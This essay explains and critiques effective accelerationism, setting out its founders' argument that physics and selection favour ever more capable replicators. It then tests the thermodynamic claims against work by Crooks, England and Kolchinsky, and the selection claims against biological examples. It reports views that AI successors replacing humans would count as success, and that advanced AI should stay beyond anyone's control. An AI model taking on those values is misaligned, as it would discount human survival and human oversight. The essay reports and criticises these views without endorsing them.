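# Effective accelerationism and the argument that the strongest replicator should win

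## What effective accelerationism is and what it argues

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose members want technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), to go as fast as possible with little central control. It began on Twitter in 2022 among pseudonymous writers, and by the end of 2023 several well-known Silicon Valley investors had put "e/acc" next to their names online. The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good and has become a major funder of AI safety work. Members of e/acc call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

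Many people who use the label "effective accelerationism" probably mean little more than optimism about technology and a dislike of regulation. The founders made a more ambitious argument, which starts from thermodynamics, moves to evolution and markets, and ends with a recommendation about AI. A blunt summary is that the strongest replicator should win, though nobody in the movement uses that phrase as a creed, and its leading figures accept different parts of the argument.

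### From a Twitter joke to a manifesto

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, announced "effective accelerationism" to his followers. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis. Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle, all writing under pseudonyms, published a newsletter the same month.

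Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google. He described the account's origins in July 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. Verdon felt watched at work and wanted to think aloud without readers judging his ideas by his employer or status. During the isolation of the pandemic he met like-minded people in Twitter's live audio rooms, and after one long session they wrote down some notes, which became the first newsletter. In the two weeks before he founded the chip company Extropic, he and bayeslord wrote a fuller statement. They published it on 10 July as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). As they say, it is "quickly put together point-form notes", but it is still the closest thing the movement has to a founding philosophical text.

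A footnote to the *Notes* credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land is a British philosopher and the central figure in accelerationism, an older family of theories that call for intensifying capitalism and technology. In the 1990s he was a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of theorists at the University of Warwick. He treats capitalism as an autonomous force that rearranges society. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, begins by warning that anyone who wants to form an opinion on the subject had "better do so quickly", because events move faster than people can deliberate about them. The founders of e/acc kept Land's picture of capitalism but added a foundation in physics and a much more cheerful tone.

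Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the movement money and fame. On 16 October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,200 words that consists largely of short declarations beginning "We believe". He argues that growth depends on technology, that free markets are the best way to discover it, and that AI and cheap energy will reinforce each other until material goods cost very little. The essay ends with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism", including Land and Beff Jezos.

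About six weeks later, on 1 December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Verdon, citing a voice comparison by a forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver as supporting evidence. Verdon began to give interviews under his own name. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), from the sympathetic newsletter Turing Church, reported that in his first video after the exposure he described e/acc as a framework that others can fork, a programmer's word for copying a project and taking it in a new direction. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed one fork, d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first.

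The movement is still active in 2026. On 1 January Andreessen's firm reissued Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a conversation about the manifesto. Verdon runs Extropic, which is developing chips that work with probabilities instead of fixed ones and zeros. On Manifold he said that his side had won the fight against heavy regulation of AI, "at least for now", and that the trend may be reversing. By his account e/acc is common among company founders in San Francisco, while worry about AI is by far the dominant view across the bay in Berkeley. He is also preparing papers that he hopes will state the philosophy more carefully. His collaborators come from the circle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who explains living systems as things that act to avoid surprise.

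### Six terms

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself and has features that affect how many copies it leaves. Genes are the usual example. Chain letters are also replicators, since people pass on alarming ones more often than dull ones.

Fitness is the expected rate at which a type leaves copies in a given environment, not a measure of its worth. A bacterium that resists penicillin has high fitness inside a patient who takes the drug, but it may have lower fitness than its rivals in a patient who does not, because resistance often takes energy.

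In natural selection, types differ in fitness and pass the difference on, so the fitter type becomes more common without anyone having to intend it. If one strain of bacteria leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than another and starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will make up more than 99 per cent after a hundred generations.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At a constant temperature and volume, it is F = U − TS, where U is the system's total internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out the energy is. Boiling water in a cold room can drive a small engine. Once the water has cooled to room temperature, the energy it lost is still in the air and walls, but it can no longer drive the engine.

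The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964. A Type I civilisation uses the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a score of about 0.73. Each full step up the scale means ten billion times more power. A civilisation that captured half of the sun's output would score about 2.

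Technocapital is technology and markets viewed as one self-reinforcing process. For example, video gamers bought graphics chips, the sales paid for better chips, researchers used those to train AI systems, and revenue from AI now pays for the next chips. Andreessen describes a "techno-capital machine" that "spirals continuously upward" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Jezos and bayeslord call the limit of this process the "technocapital singularity".

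### The argument in six premises

Jezos and bayeslord did not number their premises, and some of their bullet points do several jobs at once. Set out in order, the reasoning comes to this:

1. Physics favours matter that captures and dissipates more free energy.
2. Selection among replicators, including firms, states and AI systems, favours the more capable.
3. Open competition finds such systems better than central control does.
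4. What this process favours is what we should favour.
5. The material of a mind does not matter, so AI successors would count as success.
6. So people should speed AI up and not restrain it.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how the world works. Premises 4 and 5 are claims about what is good, and premise 6 is advice.

#### Premise 1: physics

The argument begins with the origin of life. Jezos and bayeslord borrow the physicist Jeremy England's proposal of dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by an outside energy source can drift towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate more work. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. "Favors" here means that such futures are more likely.

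They then derive biology from this. They argue that living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster, and that evolution is one case of the general physical tendency. They see intelligence as the same tendency on a shorter timescale. A lineage of animals may need thousands of generations to adapt to a new food source, while an intelligent animal can learn to exploit it within its own life. Jezos and bayeslord also suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature.

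Verdon still starts from this premise. In 2026 he told Hsu that living systems persist by capturing free energy and burning it "for sustenance and growth". He used the second law of thermodynamics to link progress to the direction of time, and called progress inevitable.

#### Premise 2: selection at every scale

Jezos and bayeslord argue that selection acts on groups as well as on individual organisms. They call states, companies and other groups formed by many agents "meta-organisms", and hold that these compete for resources much as animals do. In a capitalist economy, they argue, resources tend to go to groups that are useful to civilisation, which they regard as a still larger organism. They conclude that more intelligent forms, including AI, will be "naturally statistically favored", because greater intelligence helps a group adapt and find new resources.

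On Manifold, Verdon described the project as an attempt to "generalize Darwinian selection to all of matter". He contrasted companies, which go out of business if they have a bad culture, with governments, which are much harder to get rid of when they are badly run. For that reason, he expects governments to be slower and worse at making policy.

The slogan "accelerate or die" comes from this argument. Hsu asked Verdon to imagine a world in two halves, one that slows AI down and one that builds it as fast as it can. Hsu expected the fast half to dominate and the slow half to become irrelevant, and Verdon agreed. Verdon applies the same reasoning to individuals, arguing that people who build useful technology gain money and status, and that their ideas and genes have a better chance of spreading than those of a "full doomer" in a bunker.

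#### Premise 3: competition against control

If capitalism shifts resources towards whatever makes good use of them, then it is, for Jezos and bayeslord, a kind of intelligence, and a better one than any planner. Their positive argument rests on a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the form they give it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it:

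d(mean fitness)/dt ∝ Var(fitness)

If every member of a population is equally fit, selection can't raise the average fitness. The more the members differ in fitness, the faster the average rises. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to economies, arguing that a society that lets people try many different things, including things that fail, will adapt faster than one that makes everybody do the same.

They also give reasons why central control should fail on its own terms:

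- Planners work with models too simple to predict what an intervention will do.
- Information reaches them late and incomplete, and society is chaotic, so small errors grow.
- Total surveillance would not solve the problem, because planners would still have to squeeze what they saw into terms a human being can understand.
- A hierarchy is fragile. If the people at the top are corrupt the whole structure goes wrong, and reports lose accuracy on the way up.

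Verdon now often describes this in computer science terms, as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it uses the best method it knows, and explores when it tries unfamiliar methods, most of which are worse, and sometimes finds a better one. He pictures a free market as a crowd of walkers spread over a landscape of ideas. He says "doomers" want to cut off the worst outcomes, and he thinks they would cut off the best ones too, since both lie in the tails of the same distribution. When Hsu suggested that doomers would accept as much variance as possible so long as the risk of disaster for humans stayed very low, Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade".

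#### Premise 4: from what wins to what is good

The argument so far could be a forecast, but Jezos and bayeslord also make it an ethic. They write that e/acc "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'", by which they mean working with the physical bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that find and use more free energy. They say the movement's goals include both acknowledging this process and helping it along.

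In 2022 they asserted this more than they argued for it. Verdon has since argued for it against hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. He thinks this view is popular in EA, though he was unsure whether everyone there holds it. On Manifold he argued, roughly, that every living system has to capture free energy to persist, and that pleasure and pain are signals of how well a creature is doing at persisting. Pain, for example, signals a higher chance of death. But he considers these signals noisy, because people can satisfy them without getting any closer to survival, as they do with slot machines and drugs. He concludes that it would be better to aim at persistence directly and measure it by the capture of free energy, a physical quantity that does not depend on human feelings.

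The measure for a whole civilisation is then the Kardashev scale. Verdon also describes a civilisation's total intelligence as the power it commands multiplied by the intelligence it gets per watt, so one can raise it by building power plants or by building more efficient computers, which is Extropic's business. He calls more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good". He advises young people looking for a career to choose whichever of the options open to them moves civilisation furthest up the Kardashev scale.

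#### Premise 5: minds in any material

Energy and intelligence can be measured without reference to human beings, and Jezos and bayeslord openly accept this. They write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning flesh and nerve cells as the material for minds. They contrast themselves with transhumanists, who want to improve human beings through technology, and Jezos counts himself among the "post-humanists".

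One of their reasons is that most of the free energy in the universe lies far from Earth, and they think minds will have to move into non-biological materials to reach it. They also predict that the belief that only humanity's future matters will come to look as parochial as the old belief that the Earth was at the centre of the cosmos. They add that human intelligence would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots.

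Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that the successors might be clever machines with no inner experience. They write that such "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones, so selection would weed them out.

Jezos and bayeslord do not call for human extinction. The claim that AI successors would count as success is an inference from their writing. If what matters is the growth of intelligence, and intelligence can run on anything, then a future of thriving machines would be a success even if no people remained.

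#### Premise 6: speed up AI

Jezos and bayeslord want the market to find out what each new technology is good for. They argue that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing variance. They say that trying to hold civilisation in its present state would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure", because its surroundings keep changing and a static system falls behind.

Verdon has since argued that a real halt to AI would have to cover every country, or whoever kept building would win. He says this would take something like a world government with power over all large-scale computing, and that such power would attract the people who ought not to have it. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest, so he favours open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) summarises his aim as keeping advanced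 AI "beyond the control of a single corporation or government".

He also emphasizes "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a belief that helps make itself true. He argues that people who dwell on AI catastrophe steer research towards it, much as drivers drift towards whatever they look at.

### The strong version and the moderate version

Someone can accept premise 6, the advice to speed up AI, without accepting premises 4 and 5. They may believe that people will live longer and better lives if AI develops quickly in an open market. The moderate version of e/acc is that fast, open competition in AI is the best policy for human beings. The strong version is that whatever wins open competition should win, whether or not humans survive.

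The moderate and strong versions are easy to confuse because they lead to much the same advice today. But proof that rapid AI development would probably kill everyone would refute only the moderate version. A believer in the strong version could accept the proof and still support rapid development, provided that what came afterwards was intelligent and spreading.

Andreessen's manifesto belongs with the moderate version, because it borrows Land's machine but expects it to serve people. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", he writes in a line that Vice singled out, and he means human lives. He looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff" that will "expand our capabilities to unimagined heights" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also adapts a sentence from the Italian futurist Filippo Marinetti to describe technology as an assault on the forces of the unknown, "to force them to bow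 before man".

Land has no such expectation. His best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which *Notes on Blacceleration* (Dean, 2017) uses as an epigraph. According to a profile in Prospect, he loathed the language of human rights and human values and set out to debunk the idea of a common humanity behind it. He ends his 2017 essay by imagining people finally seeing acceleration as a problem and demanding that something be done. He then describes how accelerationism responds: "in its colder variants, which are those that win out, it tends to laugh" (reprinted in Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch*, 2019).

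Taken alone, these lines are closer to a prediction than to a moral claim. Land's endorsement is clearer in a blog essay, "Will-to-Think". He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values unpredictably. Land then asks more generally whether "there is anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing right, and holds that any answer other than "no" is self-contradictory. This comes close to premise 4, although Land's standard is intelligence and is not based on thermodynamics.

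Verdon is harder to classify because he draws on both versions. The *Notes* lean towards the strong one, as does a post quoted in Reason, in which Jezos tells rival AI builders that his side is making "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". But by 2023 he and bayeslord both said they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. In a post quoted by The New Atlantis, bayeslord wrote, "We think reliability engineering is valuable work", then added that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" should lose.

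The interview on Manifold in 2026 goes further in this direction. Verdon says he wants to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" between people and machines, in which neither is a parasite on the other. He talks at length about AI that cures disease, extends life and helps people redesign their own biology. On government, he says "I think my views have evolved". He used to want pure decentralisation and now sees a case for some balance. He reasons that because little information reaches the top, only a little control should come back down, just as a central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He allows that some regulation of AI might be acceptable one day, but he still thinks that none is best for now.

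Verdon also gives a reason not to take his older posts on the Jezos account as literal statements of his beliefs. He says that social media pushed every debate towards two extremes, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI and played an "instrumental character" to pull opinion back towards the middle.

It does not explain away the ethics, though. In the same 2026 interview, Verdon defended the physics-based standard of value at length, under his own name and in a friendly setting where he had no need to exaggerate. Hsu raised the objection that some people would not accept the end of humanity in exchange for any gain. Verdon said he understood the feeling, and explained it as a bias that evolution gives to every set of genes. He then recommended looking at the evolutionary competition impartially, from the outside. He said his own aim is to "maximize the coherence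 time of civilization", meaning how long it holds together.

He thinks humans who stay as they are will slowly lose fitness and die out. Others may change their genes quickly with the help of AI, or merge with machines, and there will also be purely synthetic beings with no tie to humanity. He expects all of this to happen and says he is at peace with it. So he has softened on regulation and describes the human part of the future more warmly, while premises 4 and 5 are about the same as when he and bayeslord stated them in 2022. He hopes people will flourish alongside the machines, but he does not say it would be a failure if the machines replaced them.

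## Whether physics favours the systems that use the most energy

Living things die without free energy, which plants get from light and animals get from food. Premise 1 goes much further and holds that futures become more likely the more free energy they turn into entropy. In the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord base this claim on Crooks's relation, a result in thermodynamics, and on later work that used it by Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Crooks's relation is well established, and England drew interesting conclusions from it, but premise 1 does not follow from the relation or from England's work.

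### Crooks's relation

A billiard ball rolls across a table, slows down and stops. Friction has turned its motion into heat, which is the random jiggling of atoms in the cloth and the air. The laws that govern those atoms work equally well in both directions of time, so the reverse is possible in principle. The atoms of the cloth could all happen to push the same way at once and send the ball back to where it came from. Nobody has ever seen this, and in 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published a formula for how unlikely such reversals are:

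P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path from its starting state. P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces that path if it starts at the end of the path with every velocity reversed. ΔS is the entropy that the forward process adds to the surroundings. If the surroundings have temperature T and take in heat Q, then ΔS = Q / (k_B T). Dividing by k_B, Boltzmann's constant, makes ΔS a pure number.

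The billiard table example comes from *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong that checks e/acc's physics in detail. A 170-gram ball rolling at one metre per second has 0.085 joules of energy. At room temperature k_B T is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so stopping the ball adds about 2 × 10¹⁹ units of entropy. The ball is therefore exp(2 × 10¹⁹) times more likely to stop than to start again by itself, a number with about nine billion billion digits. Without friction, the ball would produce no heat, ΔS would be zero, and a film of it would look equally plausible played forwards or backwards.

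The formula compares a film with the same film run backwards. It gives no information about whether the ball will roll left or right.

### The least heat a copy can cost

One bacterium often becomes two, but the two never turn back into one bacterium and some food. Copying is hard to reverse, so it must produce entropy. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) derives the minimum amount of entropy in three steps.

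1. Crooks's relation is about exact arrangements of atoms, while a biologist only sees "one bacterium" (state I) or "two bacteria" (state II). England therefore adds up the probabilities of all the atomic paths between the two. This gives π(I→II), the probability of going from one bacterium to two in a given time, and π(II→I), the probability of going back in the same time.

2. He averages Crooks's relation over these paths. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the equation becomes an inequality:

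   βΔQ + ΔS_int ≥ ln[π(I→II) / π(II→I)]

ΔQ is the average heat released and β is 1/(k_B T), so βΔQ is the entropy added to the surroundings. ΔS_int is the change in entropy inside the system.

3. In a very short time dt, a replicator copies itself with probability g dt, and a new copy falls back into its ingredients with probability δ dt. England puts these into the inequality, and dt cancels:

   βΔq + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ)

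In the final line, Δq is the average heat released per copy, Δs_int is the change in internal entropy per copy, g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. If copying happens a thousand times as often as reverting, each copy must produce at least ln 1000 (about 6.9) units of entropy.

The underlying relation between forward and reverse probabilities holds whether the motion is random, as England treats it, or deterministic. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), a mathematical note, derives it for the deterministic case.

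England then estimated how close the gut bacterium *E. coli* comes to the minimum. Nobody can measure how often a bacterium turns back into food, so he used an event he was confident is more probable, the spontaneous breaking of all 1.6 billion bonds that hold its proteins together. Such a bond lasts about 600 years in water, and the bacterium divides every 20 minutes. His minimum comes to about 42 units of entropy per bond. A bacterium growing at full speed in a rich broth gives off about 220, less than six times the minimum. The figure depends on how one models the disintegration, and an earlier draft, from 2012, put it at less than three times.

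England draws one conclusion that suits e/acc. Solving the inequality for g gives a maximum copying rate of δ exp(βΔq + Δs_int). So if two replicators are equally durable and well organised, the one that gives off more heat has the higher maximum copying rate.

But a physical limit on how fast a system can grow, or on how little energy it can use, does not create a tendency to grow faster or use more. Physics sets a minimum on the energy it takes to lift an aircraft to ten thousand metres, but that does not mean aircraft evolve towards burning as much fuel as possible. Airlines pay extra for ones that burn less. England himself notes that his inequality might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. He expects that other things limit its growth far more, such as the speed of the chemical reactions it depends on.

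By the same formula, a less durable or less organised replicator needs less energy to reach a given growth rate, so England suggests that a replicator can also succeed by being simpler and falling apart sooner. His example compares RNA and DNA, the two molecules that carry genetic information. A link in a strand of RNA lasts about four years in water, while a link in DNA lasts about 30 million years. For an RNA molecule that doubles every hour, he calculates a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction supplies about 10. A DNA molecule copying itself in the same way at the same speed would need 16, more than the reaction supplies, so only the RNA, which needs less energy, could grow that fast.

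### Kolchinsky's objection

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general framework but thinks the last step is wrong because of δ. England defines decay as a copy turning back into its exact ingredients, and Kolchinsky shows that nothing can both copy itself and decay in this way at steady rates per individual.

Suppose ingredients can form a replicator either with the help of an existing one (copying), at rate g, or unaided, at rate γ. Both routes turn the same ingredients into the same product, so they produce the same entropy, σ. England's inequality, applied to copying, requires σ to be at least ln(g/δ). The same reasoning, applied to a single replicator falling apart, requires σ to be at most ln(γ/δ). So g can be no greater than γ, which means the ingredients would form replicators at least as fast unaided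 as with help. This contradicts the idea of a self-replicator, for which g must be much larger than γ.

The contradiction does not arise for real replicators, because they decay into something else. A dead bacterium becomes waste rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Dying is therefore not the reverse of dividing, and the heat from one process places no general limit on the rate of the other.

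England had tried to avoid this problem by assuming that breakdown into waste is always faster than true reversal, which would let him use breakdown rates in his formula. Kolchinsky answers that this assumption can fail. RNA copying releases a by-product called pyrophosphate, and when pyrophosphate is abundant, the copying reaction can run backwards at about a minute per link, whereas ordinary breakdown takes four years.

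Where the assumption holds, the result can be too weak to matter. About one *E. coli* in 2,000 dies per generation. At that death rate, the formula's minimum for a dividing bacterium is 7.6 units of entropy, less than the cell produces by splitting one molecule of ATP, its standard fuel. The bacterium actually produces about 330 billion units, which Kolchinsky estimates is about 50 billion times the minimum.

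The more general inequality in step 2 still holds, and Kolchinsky derives it himself. England's estimate of "less than six times" relies on that inequality, so it may still be right, although Kolchinsky doubts that anyone can intuitively rank events as improbable as a bacterium disintegrating at a given moment. But the simple link between heat, growth and decay fails, and it was the part of England's 2013 paper that came closest to tying reproductive success to energy use.

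### What dissipative adaptation predicts

The *Notes* rely more heavily on a different idea, dissipative adaptation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) set out this idea in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, and it applies even to matter that does not copy itself. They consider a collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays constant. An outside force, which they call the drive, keeps doing work on the particles.

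A wine glass absorbs much more energy from a singer who hits its natural pitch than from one who misses it. Similarly, some arrangements of particles absorb more energy from a given source than others. The extra energy can push the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then lose that energy as heat, they can't easily get back. Over time they may end up in arrangements that look designed to absorb energy from that source.

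To make this precise, Perunov and colleagues compare two possible outcomes, A and B, that begin from the same state. In slightly simplified notation, their result is:

ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P_A and P_B are the probabilities of the two outcomes, and each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. The four terms are:

- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. Disordered outcomes have more of them, so this term favours disorder.
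- R is the probability of returning to the starting state in the same amount of time. Oddly, outcomes that are easier to undo do better here, because a low barrier helps traffic in both directions.
- Ψ is the average entropy that the system releases as heat on its way to the outcome. This is the dissipation term.
- Φ corrects for fluctuations. It counts against routes on which the amount of dissipation varies a lot.

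Jezos and bayeslord's claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures with more dissipation presumably comes from the logarithm on the left. If A and B are equal in everything else and A dissipates 10 units more, A is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. But if A also lies behind a high barrier that makes its R smaller than B's by a factor of e¹⁵, B is about 150 times as likely as A, even though A dissipates more. The *Notes* mention only the dissipation term. Perunov and colleagues state that their theory does not predict that systems maximise average dissipation alone.

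Some physicists summarise the result in terms that sound like premise 1. Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, write that systems "are more likely to follow trajectories that have higher dissipation". This is a fair summary of the equation only when the other terms are equal, which is rare outside specially built examples.

The term R causes the most trouble. Crooks's relation compares a path with its own reverse, so comparing two different paths requires dividing the relation for one by the relation for the other, which leaves both reverse probabilities in the result. Marsh (2022) passes on this point from an anonymous referee in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, an introduction largely sympathetic to England. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but it need not be more likely than a completely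 different path from the same starting point.

Suppose a boulder sits on a ledge, with a drop of 100 metres on its left and 10 metres on its right. Falling to the left would release ten times as much heat and be far harder to undo, but if a high lip of rock runs along the left edge, the boulder will fall to the right. To predict which way it will fall, one has to know the shape of the ledge. For real chemistry, this means knowing the barriers between an enormous number of arrangements. Perunov and colleagues admit that if one needed all the reversal probabilities, "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation".

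Ψ measures only the energy a system dissipates on the way to a state, not what it continues to dissipate after arriving. England made this distinction himself in a 2015 article, which a reader quotes in the comments on the LessWrong post. He wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". The glass absorbs a great deal of energy from a singer's voice before it breaks, but the pieces absorb very little. England concluded that we cannot assume dissipation always rises over time. This is a serious problem for e/acc, because a civilisation climbing the Kardashev scale has to keep using more energy.

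### Where models support England

Perunov and colleagues illustrate their equation with a particle on the middle of three sites in a row, with equal barriers on both sides. At first, it is equally likely to hop either way. They then make the left-hand site and its barrier rise and fall rapidly. The particle now tends to hop left, usually when the barrier is low, and each of those hops releases heat, while hops to the right release none. At the best moment in the cycle, the odds of hopping left rather than right exactly equal the exponential of the extra entropy. The dissipation term can therefore decide the outcome, but they had to design the example carefully so that a particle on either side was equally likely to return to the middle, which removed R from the comparison.

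Simulations with more parts give mixed support. In 2017 Kachman, Owen and England simulated a toy chemistry driven from outside, and Marsh considers its behaviour consistent with the idea that driven matter organises itself. He also quotes a result in which absorbing a lot of work produced lasting changes, but the final structures were worse at absorbing work than earlier ones, rather like the broken glass.

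Another simulation, Sarkar's *Physico-chemical conditions for self-replication*, varied the energies and reaction rates of simple artificial molecules to test when self-replication appears. Exponential growth appeared only under some of these conditions, when the replicator reacted with just a few kinds of molecule and was copied faster than other reactions used it up, so energy was not enough without the right chemistry. These models make it plausible that an outside drive can help matter form unusual structures, which could be relevant to the origin of life. They do not show that matter in general moves towards ever greater energy use.

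### Mercury, the Earth and the universe

If physics favoured life because life dissipates energy, one might expect a planet's energy flow to show whether anything lives there. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* tests this with Mercury. Depending on where it is in its orbit, Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth. Its radius is 0.38 times the Earth's, so the disc it presents to the sun has about 0.14 (0.38²) times the area. Mercury therefore receives between about 0.7 and 1.5 times as much sunlight in total as the Earth, and about the same amount when averaged over an orbit. Both planets turn the sunlight they absorb into heat and radiate it into space, but only the Earth has life.

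A joule of heat carries more entropy when it leaves a cooler body, and the Earth is cooler, but mainly because it is further from the sun. Sunlight becomes heat whether it falls on bare ground or on a leaf. One reader of the post thought that a tree would still dissipate more than the soil beneath it. The author replied that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil, and that a very dark solar panel connected to a heater could probably dissipate more than a tree.

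The Earth fits the theory's assumptions, since sunlight acts as the drive and cold space as the heat bath. A Petri dish that someone keeps warm and shakes regularly fits them too. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it drives it. Its free energy runs down under the ordinary second law of thermodynamics. That law does not set how fast this happens or by what route, and a universe of dead stars obeys it as well as one full of civilisations.

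Even if one ranked futures by entropy, life would hardly affect the ranking, because black holes contain vastly more entropy than stars, planets and everything on them. In the comments, the post's author imagines a galaxy-wide, Type III civilisation that steers apart two black holes, each three times the mass of the sun, to protect an inhabited system. By the author's estimate, preventing the merger would avoid more entropy than the civilisation produces in three trillion years, so the ranking would favour letting the black holes merge.

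### Physics as a guiding picture

England does not appear to have commented publicly on e/acc. The best defence of Jezos and bayeslord is that they meant the physics as a guiding picture, not a proof. They describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and people don't usually speak of having faith in a theorem. On this reading, they claim only that organised things need free energy to last, and that those which find new sources of it often spread.

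Part of this is right, and it has some support from England, who wrote in 2013 that a replicator's maximum potential fitness depends on how effectively it exploits the energy around it. A reader of the LessWrong post also defends the theory by applying it to smaller systems, such as a patch of air 100 metres above the ground. Sunlight passes almost straight through that air. If the matter there could arrange itself to catch the light, that arrangement would have an advantage under the theory, even though the ground below would have absorbed the same light anyway. Dissipative adaptation might then help explain how structure starts in particular places. The reader anticipates the objection that a theory that can only be used locally explains little at large scales. Jezos and bayeslord need the theory to work at large scales because they want a conclusion about the future of civilisation.

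The argument also blurs the difference between using up energy and using it well. The *Notes* first claims that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, and later that the favoured civilisations convert that energy "to utility". A bonfire and a steam engine can burn the same wood and in the end produce about the same entropy, but only the engine pumps water out of a mine. A more efficient computer chip, of the kind Verdon wants to build, dissipates less energy per calculation, which would count against it if dissipation were the goal.

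Physics requires any civilisation, human or machine, to use energy to stay organised. Whether those that use more will displace those that use less depends on what they are competing for and how, which is a question about selection.

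## What natural selection favours, and in what sense the winner is strongest

Premise 2 begins with the claim that selection favours the more capable. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord start from matter that is "better at replication" and end with "higher forms of intelligence", as if selection favoured both for the same reason. Intelligence does sometimes help a replicator spread, and humans cover the whole planet largely because they are clever. But many other replicators do well by being simple, blind or parasitic.

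### Four meanings of "strongest"

Someone who says that the strongest replicator wins could mean any of four things about the winner:

- It leaves copies fastest.
- It has the most power to change its surroundings and overcome opposition.
- It is the most intelligent.
- It is the most valuable, in the sense that the world is better with it than without it.

The claim that the strongest replicator wins is nearly true by definition if "strongest" means best at copying itself, since a type that keeps leaving copies faster than its rivals will come to outnumber them. If "strongest" means most powerful, intelligent or valuable, the claim is often false.

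*Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, starts life as a swimming larva with legs and a simple eye. Once a female gets inside a crab, she loses both and grows into a mass of threads that feed on it. The crab stops breeding and looks after the parasite's eggs instead. *Sacculina* has lost most of the abilities of its free-living relatives, and it leaves plenty of offspring.

A cancer cell keeps dividing after its neighbours have stopped, so its descendants make up a growing share of the tissue. It has no intelligence and it harms the patient, but biologists can still describe it with the same mathematics they use for animals. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* reviews work in which a tumour cell's interactions with its neighbours determine how fast it reproduces. The cancer's success is usually brief, because nearly all cancers die with the patient.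 Selection among the cells of one body favours the cancer, while selection among animals favours those that suppress it. Jezos and bayeslord hold that selection works at every scale, but they don't discuss what happens when selection at one scale opposes selection at another.

The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has eyes in rivers but has lost them in dark caves, where vision is of no use. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that vision takes up 15 per cent of the resting metabolism of a one-gram fish and 5 per cent of that of an 8.5-gram fish.

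Biologists still disagree about whether selection removed cavefish's eyes to save energy. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, think that selection and the build-up of mutations that do no harm to an animal that can't see anyway probably both contributed. Cavefish embryos still begin to form eyes, which then degenerate, so any saving probably comes from not maintaining them in the adult. On either explanation, the fish lost a sophisticated ability because it no longer helped them to reproduce. Culver and colleagues also cite an estimate that evolution probably reduces or removes features ten times as often as it builds them up.

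Larger brains also have trade-offs. When biologists bred guppies for larger brains, the females did better on a learning task involving numbers after only two generations. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

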